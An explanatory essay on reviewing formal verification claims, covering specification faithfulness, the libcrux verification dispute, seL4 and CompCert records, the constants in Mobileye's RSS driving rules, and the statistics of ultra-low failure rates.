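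To detect this, the benchmark takes the states before and after an action from logs of the real system and checks whether the description allows that step. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax in 2026 but averaged about 46% on this check. In one case, Claude Sonnet wrote a description of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader, that kept every vote a server had cast. The real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one, so the description allowed vote counts that could never occur.

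In the 2025 results for Etcd, the best description satisfied 92.31% of the safety and progress requirements but matched only 15.38% of the actions in the code. A proof that this description behaves well would have shown little about Etcd's actual code. The team's specialised agent, Specula, now gets a perfect score on the benchmark's current tasks. That score covers only the behaviour recorded in the logs, and in one run the logs contained no example of a certain locking operation.

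### The two texts of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's proof that a smooth flow under these equations can break down in finite time exists as a written paper and as Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the code does not always follow the written argument.

One example is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function in terms of the derivatives of another function, F. In the paper, m + 4 derivatives of F are enough, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The difference comes from how the two versions control an infinite sum. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in Lean, and the faster decay requires one more derivative. Another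 example is a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean version has an additional quantity and a different proof.

A simpler example shows why such differences arise. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When asked to put this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument the user wanted to check is still wrong.

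Their objection is about whether the two texts correspond. They write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. Lean proves the main result without the stronger form of Lemma 8.6, so the result does not depend on that form. The discrepancy still matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma as printed, because Lean has not checked that version. The problem is milder than the one in OpenAI's Paper 194, where the code did not state the main theorem at all.

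Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator but doesn't prevent people from settling what one specification means, especially if they can ask whoever wrote the original.

Following a paper's written proof can expose gaps in it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a system, Theo, that tries to preserve a paper's assumptions and proof strategy as well as its theorems. This approach exposed a gap in a published proof from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A translator free to find its own proof might have avoided the gap without anybody noticing it. But users of a safety guarantee rely on the theorem, so a reviewer should check its statement and definitions first.

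### Questions to ask about a specification

A reviewer can first check who wrote the specification and what they worked from. Baumann and colleagues warn that people who derive a specification from the code may copy the code's mistakes into it. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) describes a related problem with his own restaurant's payment system. Claude models wrote the payment code and also audited it, using an emulator of the payment company's service. The code and the emulator contained the same mistake about the service's replies. A single test against the company's own test service showed that an entire recovery procedure could never run, which the audit could not have found. A specification is better evidence if someone who has not seen the code wrote it from the customer's requirements.

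Next, the reviewer should find out who checked the specification against the requirements. The disagreement over the matrix statement suggests that more than one person should check, and at least one of them should know the conventions of the formal language. Asking an AI model to translate the specification back into plain words can expose an omission. But as Bastounis and colleagues note, the back-translation may also be unfaithful, so somebody has to compare it with the formal text.

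The makers should also be able to name bad systems that the specification rejects. For a sorting program, these should include one that returns nothing and one that drops duplicates. Dubray tested his checking method this way. Correct descriptions of the payment system passed all 101 test steps. When he removed one rule at a time, each damaged version failed exactly the three steps that depended on the missing rule. If the makers can't name a plausible bad system that the specification rejects, the reviewer should write a bad system and see whether it passes.

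Finally, the reviewer should check which known incidents the specification would have caught. The 2020 model of WPA2 passes this test, because it exhibits KRACK when the researchers leave out the countermeasures. KRACK was unknown in 2005, but a reviewer then could have used incidents in older systems. Attackers could already exploit repeated encryption streams in WEP, an earlier Wi-Fi standard. A reviewer checking whether the 2005 proof ruled out the same failure in WPA2 would have had to look at what resets the packet counter.

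## Find where the proof stops

The *verification boundary* is the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. Every verified system has one, even if its specification is perfect, because proving a whole computer correct from the silicon up is impractical. To draw the line, a reviewer lists what the makers have proved, what they trust, and what connects the two.

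Suppose a company builds a phone's address book around a verified binary search:

- Proved: the search function.
- Trusted: the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system and the processor.
- Joining the two: the code that sorts the contacts before a search, and the code that uses the result.

The joining code has no proof either, but it belongs in a separate list because it can spoil the guarantee in two ways. If it adds a new contact at the end without sorting, the precondition is false and the theorem no longer applies. If it treats a result of −1 as a position in the list, the app crashes even though the search gave the right answer.

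In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions. Human reviewers can concentrate on the trusted lines, which are about 0.4% as long as the proof. The theorems are about the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to a news report, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs don't cover group chats, the phone apps, side channels or key generation. Key generation is a serious omission because encryption with a predictable key protects nothing, so a reviewer would want to know how else people have checked it.

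### Fetzer's argument

However good the proof, the trusted list never becomes empty. The philosopher James Fetzer drew a radical conclusion from this in a 1988 article in Communications of the ACM, later reprinted as *Program Verification* (2001). The argument has three steps:

1. A proof derives its conclusion from axioms, so it can only establish facts about abstract things, such as an algorithm or an idealised machine.
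2. A running program is a physical process. Whether a real computer follows the axioms is a question of cause and effect, which people can only answer by observation, and observation never gives certainty.
3. Therefore no proof can guarantee what will happen when a real computer runs the program.

Fetzer concluded that program verification, understood as such a guarantee, is impossible even in theory.

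Row-hammer attacks illustrate the second step. Proofs about programs normally assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, a program accesses some cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such an attack doesn't refute a proof, because the proof was about a model of the machine, but it matters to anyone who relies on the machine itself.

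Fetzer's article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, objected that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification, which was never meant to guarantee correctness absolutely. Peter Ladkin gave a shorter reply in *Fetzer* (2019). He argued that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that if the specification is true of everything, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, even on real hardware. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only for specifications that require nothing. If a specification requires a particular result, the proof needs an assumption about the machine, and Fetzer's second step applies again.

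The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. In a later online exchange, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and most people in the field would ask for no more than that.

Fetzer is right about what a proof can't do, but this limit isn't unique to proofs. Murray and van Oorschot note that fuzzing gives assurance only if the deployed software never reaches a state the fuzzer didn't visit, and that condition is very unlikely to hold for most programs. Proofs also depend on conditions, but people can often list and examine them. Fetzer's argument therefore rules out unconditional claims, such as "this system cannot fail", but not conditional ones. The value of a conditional claim depends on how many conditions it has, how well people have tested them, and whether customers hear about them.

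### The libcrux dispute

In 2026 two companies argued in public about where one such boundary lay. Cryspen sells high-assurance software. It develops libcrux, a library of cryptographic functions, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages under a published standard called HPKE. Projects at Google and Signal use code from these libraries. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's marketing as saying that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". (Later versions of Symbolic Software's posts call the company CE Labs.)

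Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, reported thirteen vulnerabilities in these libraries in *Verification Theatre* (2026). Eleven were new. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code:

| Part of the software | Fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHA-3 hashing on some ARM processors | Wrong arguments in a substitute for a missing instruction | Different keys and signatures on different machines |
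| Code for Signal's post-quantum messaging | Inconsistent byte order | Messages that users could not decrypt |
| Key exchange in hpke-rs | No check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can make the keys predictable |
| Message counter in hpke-rs | A 32-bit counter returns to zero | Repeated encryption streams |
| ECDSA signatures | Two valid forms of every signature | Anyone can turn one valid signature into another |
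| Ed25519 key generation | Five bits of the random seed overwritten | 2^251 possible seeds instead of 2^256 |
| Decryption in libcrux-psq | An invalid message treated as a fatal error | One bad message crashes the process |
| Size check in ML-DSA signatures | A limit about twice too large | A check that never rejects anything |
| Hint check in ML-DSA signatures | Tests the previous row's count, not the current one | Malformed signatures can pass |

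The message counter overflows its 32-bit range after about 4.3 billion messages, the same kind of error as the midpoint overflow in Java's binary search. The software then encrypts new messages with old packet numbers under the same key, as devices did in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. The code checked for overflow, but it compared the counter with 2^96 − 1, which a 32-bit number can never reach.

The crash in libcrux-psq shows how a program can fail in the unverified code around a verified function. The verified decryption function correctly returned an error when a message was invalid, but the surrounding code turned that error into a crash. The line that would have handled the error properly was commented out.

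Some of the nine are minor. Nobody can search 2^251 seeds, as Symbolic Software concedes. Having two forms of a signature is a problem only for some uses. Bitcoin's rules forbid it because changing a signature can change the transaction's identifier.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had reported the SHA-3 fault in November 2025, before the dispute. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen fixed the fault without announcing it, and an outside developer issued the only security advisory.

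Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He explained that verification doesn't make a library free of bugs, that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that much of the surrounding code needs ordinary review and testing. He described libcrux as young and not yet fully verified, and admitted that he had introduced the SHA-3 fault himself. He mentioned one other recent bug, in Ed25519, but not the faults in hpke-rs. The argument came to centre on his sentence "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

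Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported three bugs in reply. One was a wrong rounding constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method, designed to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on a key.

Another was a missing conversion in the same specification. ML-KEM works with polynomials in two forms, ordinary and transformed, and the transformed form makes multiplication fast. The specification added a transformed polynomial to two ordinary ones without converting it back, which is like adding yen to dollars. The Rust code did the conversion, and a comment beside it gave the right formula.

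The remaining bug was a false lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers. The lemma stated that every result fits into a single bit, but the results can be anything from 0 to 4,095. A developer had apparently copied the lemma for 1-bit numbers without changing the bound.

### How a false lemma passed

A working proof checker should reject that lemma, but the project's normal builds never ran the checker on it. Cryspen's developers translate their Rust code into F*, a language with a built-in prover. F* users can *admit* a statement, which makes the tool accept it without proof. This is useful during development, when some proofs are unfinished and others take a long time to run.

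The build files for libcrux contained a list of slow modules and a setting that decided whether to verify them. The default was "no", which made F* accept everything on the list without proof, including the module with the false lemma. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that changed the setting to "yes". The procedure that should have proved the lemma also accepts every goal when F* runs in its lenient "lax" mode.

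A reader who wanted to know the status of this module could find three answers:

| Source | Status of the module |
| --- | --- |
| Verification status page | "yes" for lax checking, runtime safety and correctness |
| Comment at the top of the file | Lax |
| Build configuration | Admitted by default |

The module that links ML-KEM encryption to its specification was also admitted, and the status page again had "yes" in all three columns. This explains how the two faults in the specification lasted from August 2024 until 2026. The code and the specification gave different results, so a real attempt to prove that they agree would have failed, and the developers would have found the faults. Symbolic Software therefore seems mistaken when it writes that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

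Bhargavan writes that all the code must be reverified before a change is merged. This doesn't match the build settings, unless "reverify" includes runs in which F* skips the slow modules. Such a run can succeed even if one of those modules contains a false lemma.

A few days later, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) added the two ML-DSA faults from the table above and a fourth fault on the proof side. ML-DSA is a digital signature standard. The ML-DSA proofs for Intel processors use a definition of multiplication that takes two numbers, x and y, and returns x times x instead of x times y. The definition is hidden from the prover, which relies instead on unproved statements about multiplication, such as that anything times zero is zero.

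The unproved statements describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does, so a proof that uses only them may well be right about the real machine. But the definition contradicts them, and one can prove anything from a contradiction, so the foundation needs to be fixed. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on it is worthless, but its own description supports a weaker conclusion.

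According to the same post, the ML-DSA build file marks 27 modules as verified, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but the top-level code for generating keys, signing and checking signatures is on the admitted list. This finding probably matters more to customers, because someone who buys a verified signature library would expect the proof to cover signatures.

### Who was right

Both companies' headlines went too far. None of the four faults in specifications and proofs made the running software compute a wrong result. For ML-KEM, *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* (bshastry, 2026) provides independent evidence, reporting no disagreements in about 181 million comparisons between libraries, including libcrux. "Bugs in verified code" is therefore misleading, because the code was correct and the faults were in its specification. Calling them vulnerabilities is also odd, since no attacker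 could exploit them.

Cryspen can defend its statement only if "verified" means just the modules whose proofs F* had actually checked. But in that case its status page was wrong, and customers had been relying on the wrong boundary between verified and unverified code. This mistake matters more to a reviewer, because a careful customer would have checked the status page.

An advisory from Cryspen (2026), published on the same day as Bhargavan's post, lists repairs to the Ed25519 fault and the crash and credits Kobeissi with reporting both. On 4 March Cryspen merged repairs to the two faults in ML-DSA signature checking, again crediting him. Bhargavan also announced clearer documentation and a clearer policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Symbolic Software alleges that Cryspen had first blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, and that Cryspen's chief executive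 then merged the same fixes under his own name. Bhargavan doesn't discuss this in his post, though he asks reviewers to work with the company "constructively" and to be patient.

Each side had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen's business depends on the reputation of verified code. Symbolic Software sells audits, an alternative source of assurance, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), which Symbolic Software published in March, reports five more bugs in related projects. These interests are a reason to discount the adjectives and the accounts of who behaved badly. They matter less for the technical findings, which anyone can check against the public code.

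### Five ways a boundary fails

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen cases into five types. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises them roughly as follows. The examples come from the cases above.

| Type of failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Processor-specific instructions don't behave as the model assumes | SHA-3 on some ARM machines |
| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | The all-zero secret; the crash on a bad message |
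| The specification is consistent but leaves out something users need | Two valid forms of an ECDSA signature |
| Code that assembles verified parts uses the wrong order or the wrong variable | Ed25519 bits overwritten before hashing instead of after |
| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The lemma about 12-bit numbers |

A reviewer who reads only the unproved code will miss failures of specification and proof in the code that is supposed to be safe. The translation from Rust to F* is also something the proof assumes is correct. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi built five insecure programs that compile, pass their tests and go through the translator without a warning.

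Kobeissi then compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects handled them differently. Amazon states that its proofs cover parts of its library, reruns them automatically after every change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has verified for which processor. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a paper about this library, names the algorithms in its proofs, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384, so nobody should assume that the proofs cover the rest. The developers of mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code that Amazon uses, publish a document on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs, and ask readers to report any overlooked risks.

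Documenting where the proofs stop doesn't fix the bugs outside them, but it lets users of Amazon's library know which parts need testing. Cryspen is a small company, and rerunning slow proofs takes time and money, but it could change "yes" to "admitted" on a status page with almost no effort.

### What verification still buys

The libcrux case could leave the impression that proofs achieve little. Evidence from several older projects points the other way.

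*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains the theorem about the C compiler CompCert. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the theorem guarantees that the resulting assembly code behaves as the source code prescribes. Researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results.

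The researchers who tested compilers with Csmith, whose findings the seL4 project quotes, found bugs in the "middle end" of every compiler except CompCert. The middle end transforms and optimises the program, and CompCert has a proof for this part. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

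CompCert has had bugs, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that some could make it produce incorrect code without warning. Csmith found the earlier bugs outside the proved middle end. Monniaux and Boulmé say the remaining risks are in places such as the formal descriptions of C and the processor's instructions, and the hand-written code that runs alongside the verified code.

Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, show the same pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. All 16 were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, or the "shim layer" that connects verified code to the operating system. On a mailing list for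 safety engineers, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, thought the quoted summary of the study was misleading and added a passage from the paper. It reported that the researchers had spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and had found none. This is an impressive result because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

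HACL* is an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, and libcrux contains code from it. Bhargavan, who helped to create it, gives these figures:

- The developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly.
- Another 1,800 lines of C, about 1.3% as much, are unverified connecting code.
- In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs.
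- More commonly, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines, for example in code that handles the byte order of a particular processor.

The operating-system kernel seL4 has the longest record. Its developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since they completed the proof in 2009. They did find small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in versions of the kernel that have no proof, such as the multicore version. The comparison is useful because the same team wrote the verified and unverified parts.

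"No bugs in verified code" is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a proof is valid, the code cannot depart from its specification, so any failure must come from the specification, an assumption or other code. A record of no bugs therefore mainly shows that the proofs were valid. The HACL* and seL4 records also come from the projects' own developers. The Csmith result is stronger because outsiders counted wrong output from the whole compiler, wherever the fault was. A customer should likewise ask how often the complete product failed, compared with a similar product without proofs.

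### Questions for the authors

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model for what authors should disclose. It is a public page in ordinary technical English, and it answers most of what a reviewer needs to ask:

- *Which code has no proof, and how much of it is there?* For seL4 on ARM processors, the answer is about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of boot code. With numbers like these a reviewer can estimate the work of checking the rest by hand. "Some low-level components" would not be enough.
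- *What must users do to keep the guarantee valid?* Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so the developers tell users that the drivers for them need verification too. For hpke-rs, an answer might have been "never send more than 4.3 billion messages with one key".
- *Which assumptions do the authors already know to be false?* The seL4 proof that secrets don't leak assumes that its model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can escape. The developers write: "We know this not to be the case." They explain that timing channels are outside the proof.
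- *Where does the proof depend on human judgement?* In the part about virtual memory, the seL4 developers had to identify by hand the conditions that the proof needs. They warn that the machine doesn't check whether they found them all.
- *Does the proof cover the version that the customer will run?* Not every seL4 property holds for every processor and configuration, and the project keeps a list of which ones do.

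Another question, raised by the libcrux dispute but not covered on seL4's page, is which statements the prover accepts without proof in a normal build. Authors should be able to supply either the log of a complete run with nothing admitted or a list of what is still admitted. A reviewer can also check without their help. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Kobeissi's audit method needs only a text editor and standard command-line tools. The reviewer searches the build files for modules that the prover skips, compares constants and steps in the specification with the published standard, confirms that the proofs reach the prover, and then compares the findings with the documentation. For libcrux, a search for "ADMIT" would have led to the list of skipped modules.

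## Ask where each number comes from

Many guarantees contain numbers, such as a time limit, a braking rate, a probability or a key length, and how much the guarantee is worth often depends on them. "The system fails at most once in N hours" is a weak promise for N = 10 and a very strong one for N = 10^9. In differential privacy, the strength of the protection depends on a single number, epsilon.

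A reviewer should list every number in the theorem, the assumptions and the specification, and find out where each one came from. There are three acceptable answers:

- **Somebody derived it** from other stated quantities. The limit of 2^30 elements for Java's old binary search follows from the width of a Java integer, and anyone can redo the calculation.
- **Somebody measured it.** The reviewer then needs the data, the conditions of the measurement and the margin of error.
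- **Somebody chose it for a stated reason.** Speed limits are numbers of this kind. People can disagree with the reason, but they know what they are disagreeing with.

The reviewer then changes the number and recalculates the conclusion. If the conclusion barely changes, the number's origin doesn't matter much, but if the conclusion changes a lot, the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence for that number.

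### A constant copied from the line above

The rounding constant in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM is wrong. Somebody should have derived the correct value. ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To save space, it compresses each of them to d bits and later expands it. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, the official standard, defines the expansion ("decompression") of a compressed number x as 3329 · x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number.

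Whole-number division on a computer normally rounds down, so 17 / 10 gives 1. To round to the nearest whole number instead, programmers first add half the divisor, so (17 + 5) / 10 gives 2, while (14 + 5) / 10 still gives 1. This works for any even divisor N because adding N/2 reaches the next multiple of N only when the remainder is at least N/2. Decompression divides by 2^d, so the right constant to add is half of that, 2^(d−1).

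The libcrux specification added 1664 instead. Symbolic Software traced the number to the compression function directly above, which divides by 3329. Half of 3329, rounded down, is 1664, so the constant is correct there and wrong one function later. For d = 1 and x = 0 the specification gives

(0 · 3329 + 1664) / 2 = 832,

whereas the correct formula gives (0 · 3329 + 1) / 2, which rounds down to 0. The error shrinks as d grows:

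| d | x | Result with 1664 | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Zero times anything is zero, so zero must decompress to zero. Checking this would have exposed the mistake, because the specification gives the wrong result for every d from 1 to 10. It gives the right result for d = 11, where 1664 / 2048 rounds down to 0. Symbolic Software writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for the five values of d that ML-KEM uses, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

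The libcrux developers could have proved a more sophisticated property and still had the wrong constant. NIST points out that decompressing a number and compressing it again always returns the original, and this is also true with the faulty formula for every d below 12. With d = 1, for example, the formula decompresses 0 to 832, and compression turns 832 into 2 · 832 / 3329 = 0.4998, which rounds back to 0.

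The faulty formula barely passes, since 833 would compress to 1. ML-KEM adds small random errors to hide the message. The correct values, 0 and 1,665, can absorb errors of about 830 in either direction, but an error of +1 is enough to flip a bit stored as 832. A program that followed the specification would have garbled practically every message. The real program used the right constant, so users never noticed.

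*Crucible*, an open-source test framework, now has 78 tests that check ML-KEM programs for faults such as incorrect rounding. A reviewer can test a specification in the same way by working out its formulas for zero, one and the largest permitted value.

### How far behind a self-driving car should stay

A constant can also describe the world, and then nobody can derive it from the mathematics alone. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to make the legal duty of care precise enough for proofs. No car can guarantee that others won't crash into it, so the goal is for a self-driving car never to cause an accident.

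The simplest rule tells a car how much distance to keep from the car ahead. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean the following:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
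- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- B is the greatest braking that the front car applies.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that obeys this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

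Let both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 m.

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 80.1 and the safe distance to about 39 m. Changing this one number halves the gap, although the theorem and its proof stay the same. If the makers assume 6 m/s² but the car manages only 4, perhaps because of worn tyres, it will still keep a gap of only 39 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, the rear car will hit it at about 18 m/s, or 64 km/h.

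Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and that the rear car can't know how hard the front car is able to brake. A high value of B is safer but leads to very defensive driving. If B is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in this example means a gap of 135 m. They conclude that regulators should set the values, which could differ between robots and human drivers and between dry and icy roads. The numbers are therefore choices based on a stated trade-off between safety and the flow of traffic.

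The formula is also correct only if b is smaller than B. A reader could easily miss this condition, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention it in the middle of the proof but leave it out of the statement that they prove. Yet they also suggest a larger b for robotic cars, because these can brake more effectively than human drivers. If b = 8 and B = 5, with everything else as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But if the two cars drive bumper to bumper and the front one brakes, they collide at once, because the rear car needs half a second to respond. They need a gap of about 2.9 m. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, and here they collide long before that.

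Critics of RSS have objected to both its logic and its numbers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the proposal uses the language of differential equations but doesn't state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this objection. It describes RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, and proves that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The proof also carries over to Python code, which the researchers used to check how well the model agrees with a simulation.

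A better proof doesn't help with the choice of numbers. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines these numbers and finds that slopes, curves and road surfaces complicate the formula, especially when conditions change while a car is braking. It also extends the formula to cover collisions partway through braking. If the makers allow for the worst case everywhere, no distance is certain to be safe in some situations, and the cars become very timid. For example, if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road while the rear car manages only 1 m/s² on a patch of ice, the formula requires a gap of about 440 m.

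Measurement can narrow the range of sensible values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the subject, lists a study that calibrated the car-following rule against recordings of everyday driving. Such recordings show how people usually brake, but they include few emergencies, and the guarantee depends on how hard the front car might brake in an emergency.

RSS has influenced a modest form of regulation. In 2022 the engineering organisation IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions behind safety models for automated vehicles. It lists the kinds of assumption a model should make about other road users, including how hard they may brake, but doesn't set their values. So a reviewer can't accept "complies with RSS" as a complete claim. The makers have to give their values of ρ, a, b and B, and say who chose them and on what evidence.

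### One failure in a billion hours

The RSS paper also sets a target of 10^−9 deaths per hour of driving. People cause about one fatal accident per million hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. They also associate the figure with aviation standards. A target can be chosen for reasons like these, but a company that claims to have met it needs evidence, which tests can hardly supply.

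Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Somebody who wants 99% confidence that the rate is below 10^−9 must test for so long that a system with a rate of 10^−9 or more would have had at most a 1% chance of passing:

e^(−t / 10^9) ≤ 0.01, so t ≥ 10^9 · ln 100 ≈ 4.6 × 10^9 hours.

One machine would need about 525,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 10^9 hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. This is too short for 99% confidence, because a system that just misses the target has a 37% chance of running that long without a failure.

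A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, could collect the hours in twelve to thirteen years. But the public would be taking part in the test, and the result would apply only to the software that ran during those years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing one line of the planning software means collecting the hours again.

Two papers from 1993 set out the problem for software in general. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical methods can't establish such low failure rates, whether engineers rely on one program or on several redundant ones. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a long run without failures entitles people to expect. If every failure rate seemed equally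 plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After a system runs for a million hours of testing without a failure, the chance that it runs another million without one is only one half. We can be 99% confident only about the next 10,000 hours or so. Somebody who had strong reasons to trust the system before the test may expect more, but much of that confidence then comes from those reasons.

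Engineers often try to reach a tiny probability by multiplying larger ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that their method can bring the risk from sensing errors down to 10^−9 per hour with only about 10^5 hours of recorded driving. This works only if at least two independent subsystems, such as cameras and radar, can detect every object. If each of two subsystems misses something dangerous in one hour out of 30,000, which is a rate people can measure, and the misses are independent, both will do so in one hour out of 900 million.

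The weak point is the assumption that the two subsystems fail independently. If 1% of one subsystem's failures coincide with the other's, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, then both fail in one hour out of 3 million, 300 times as often as if they were independent. Measuring such a small overlap would again require a very long test. Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption for redundant software, arguing that nobody can confirm by experiment that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

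A formal proof doesn't supply the missing number either. It can completely rule out a kind of failure if its assumptions hold, but people are rarely sure of the assumptions to one part in a billion. Suppose an assumption has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, and that the system would then fail once in 100,000 hours. This doubt alone adds 10^−8 per hour to the expected failure rate, ten times the target. When a company claims 10^−9, a reviewer should ask for the full calculation and look for the factor nobody has measured.

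### A factor lost in the proof

Some proofs themselves make a number worse, and one has to read the bound to see by how much. When a cryptographic proof turns an attacker into a solver for a hard mathematical problem, the conversion may lose a factor L, so that an attacker who succeeds with probability p yields a solver that succeeds with probability p / L. Read the other way round, this gives a limit on the attacker:

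chance of breaking the scheme ≤ L × chance of solving the problem.

If experts believe that nobody with a given amount of computing power can solve the problem with probability above 2^−80, and L is 2^60, the proof limits the attacker's chance of success to 2^−20, or about one in a million. That is a weak guarantee for a service with a million users. If L were 2^90, the limit would be 2^10. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem would still be true but would not limit the attacker at all.

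In the security proof for Full Domain Hash, a way of signing messages with RSA, such a factor comes from a guess. A hash function turns each message into a number, and the signer signs that number. The proof treats the hash function as a source of random answers that the attacker can query. The solver puts its RSA problem into one of those answers and succeeds only if the attacker forges a signature for that message. If the attacker queries the hash function 2^60 times, the solver picks the right answer with a probability of only 2^−60.

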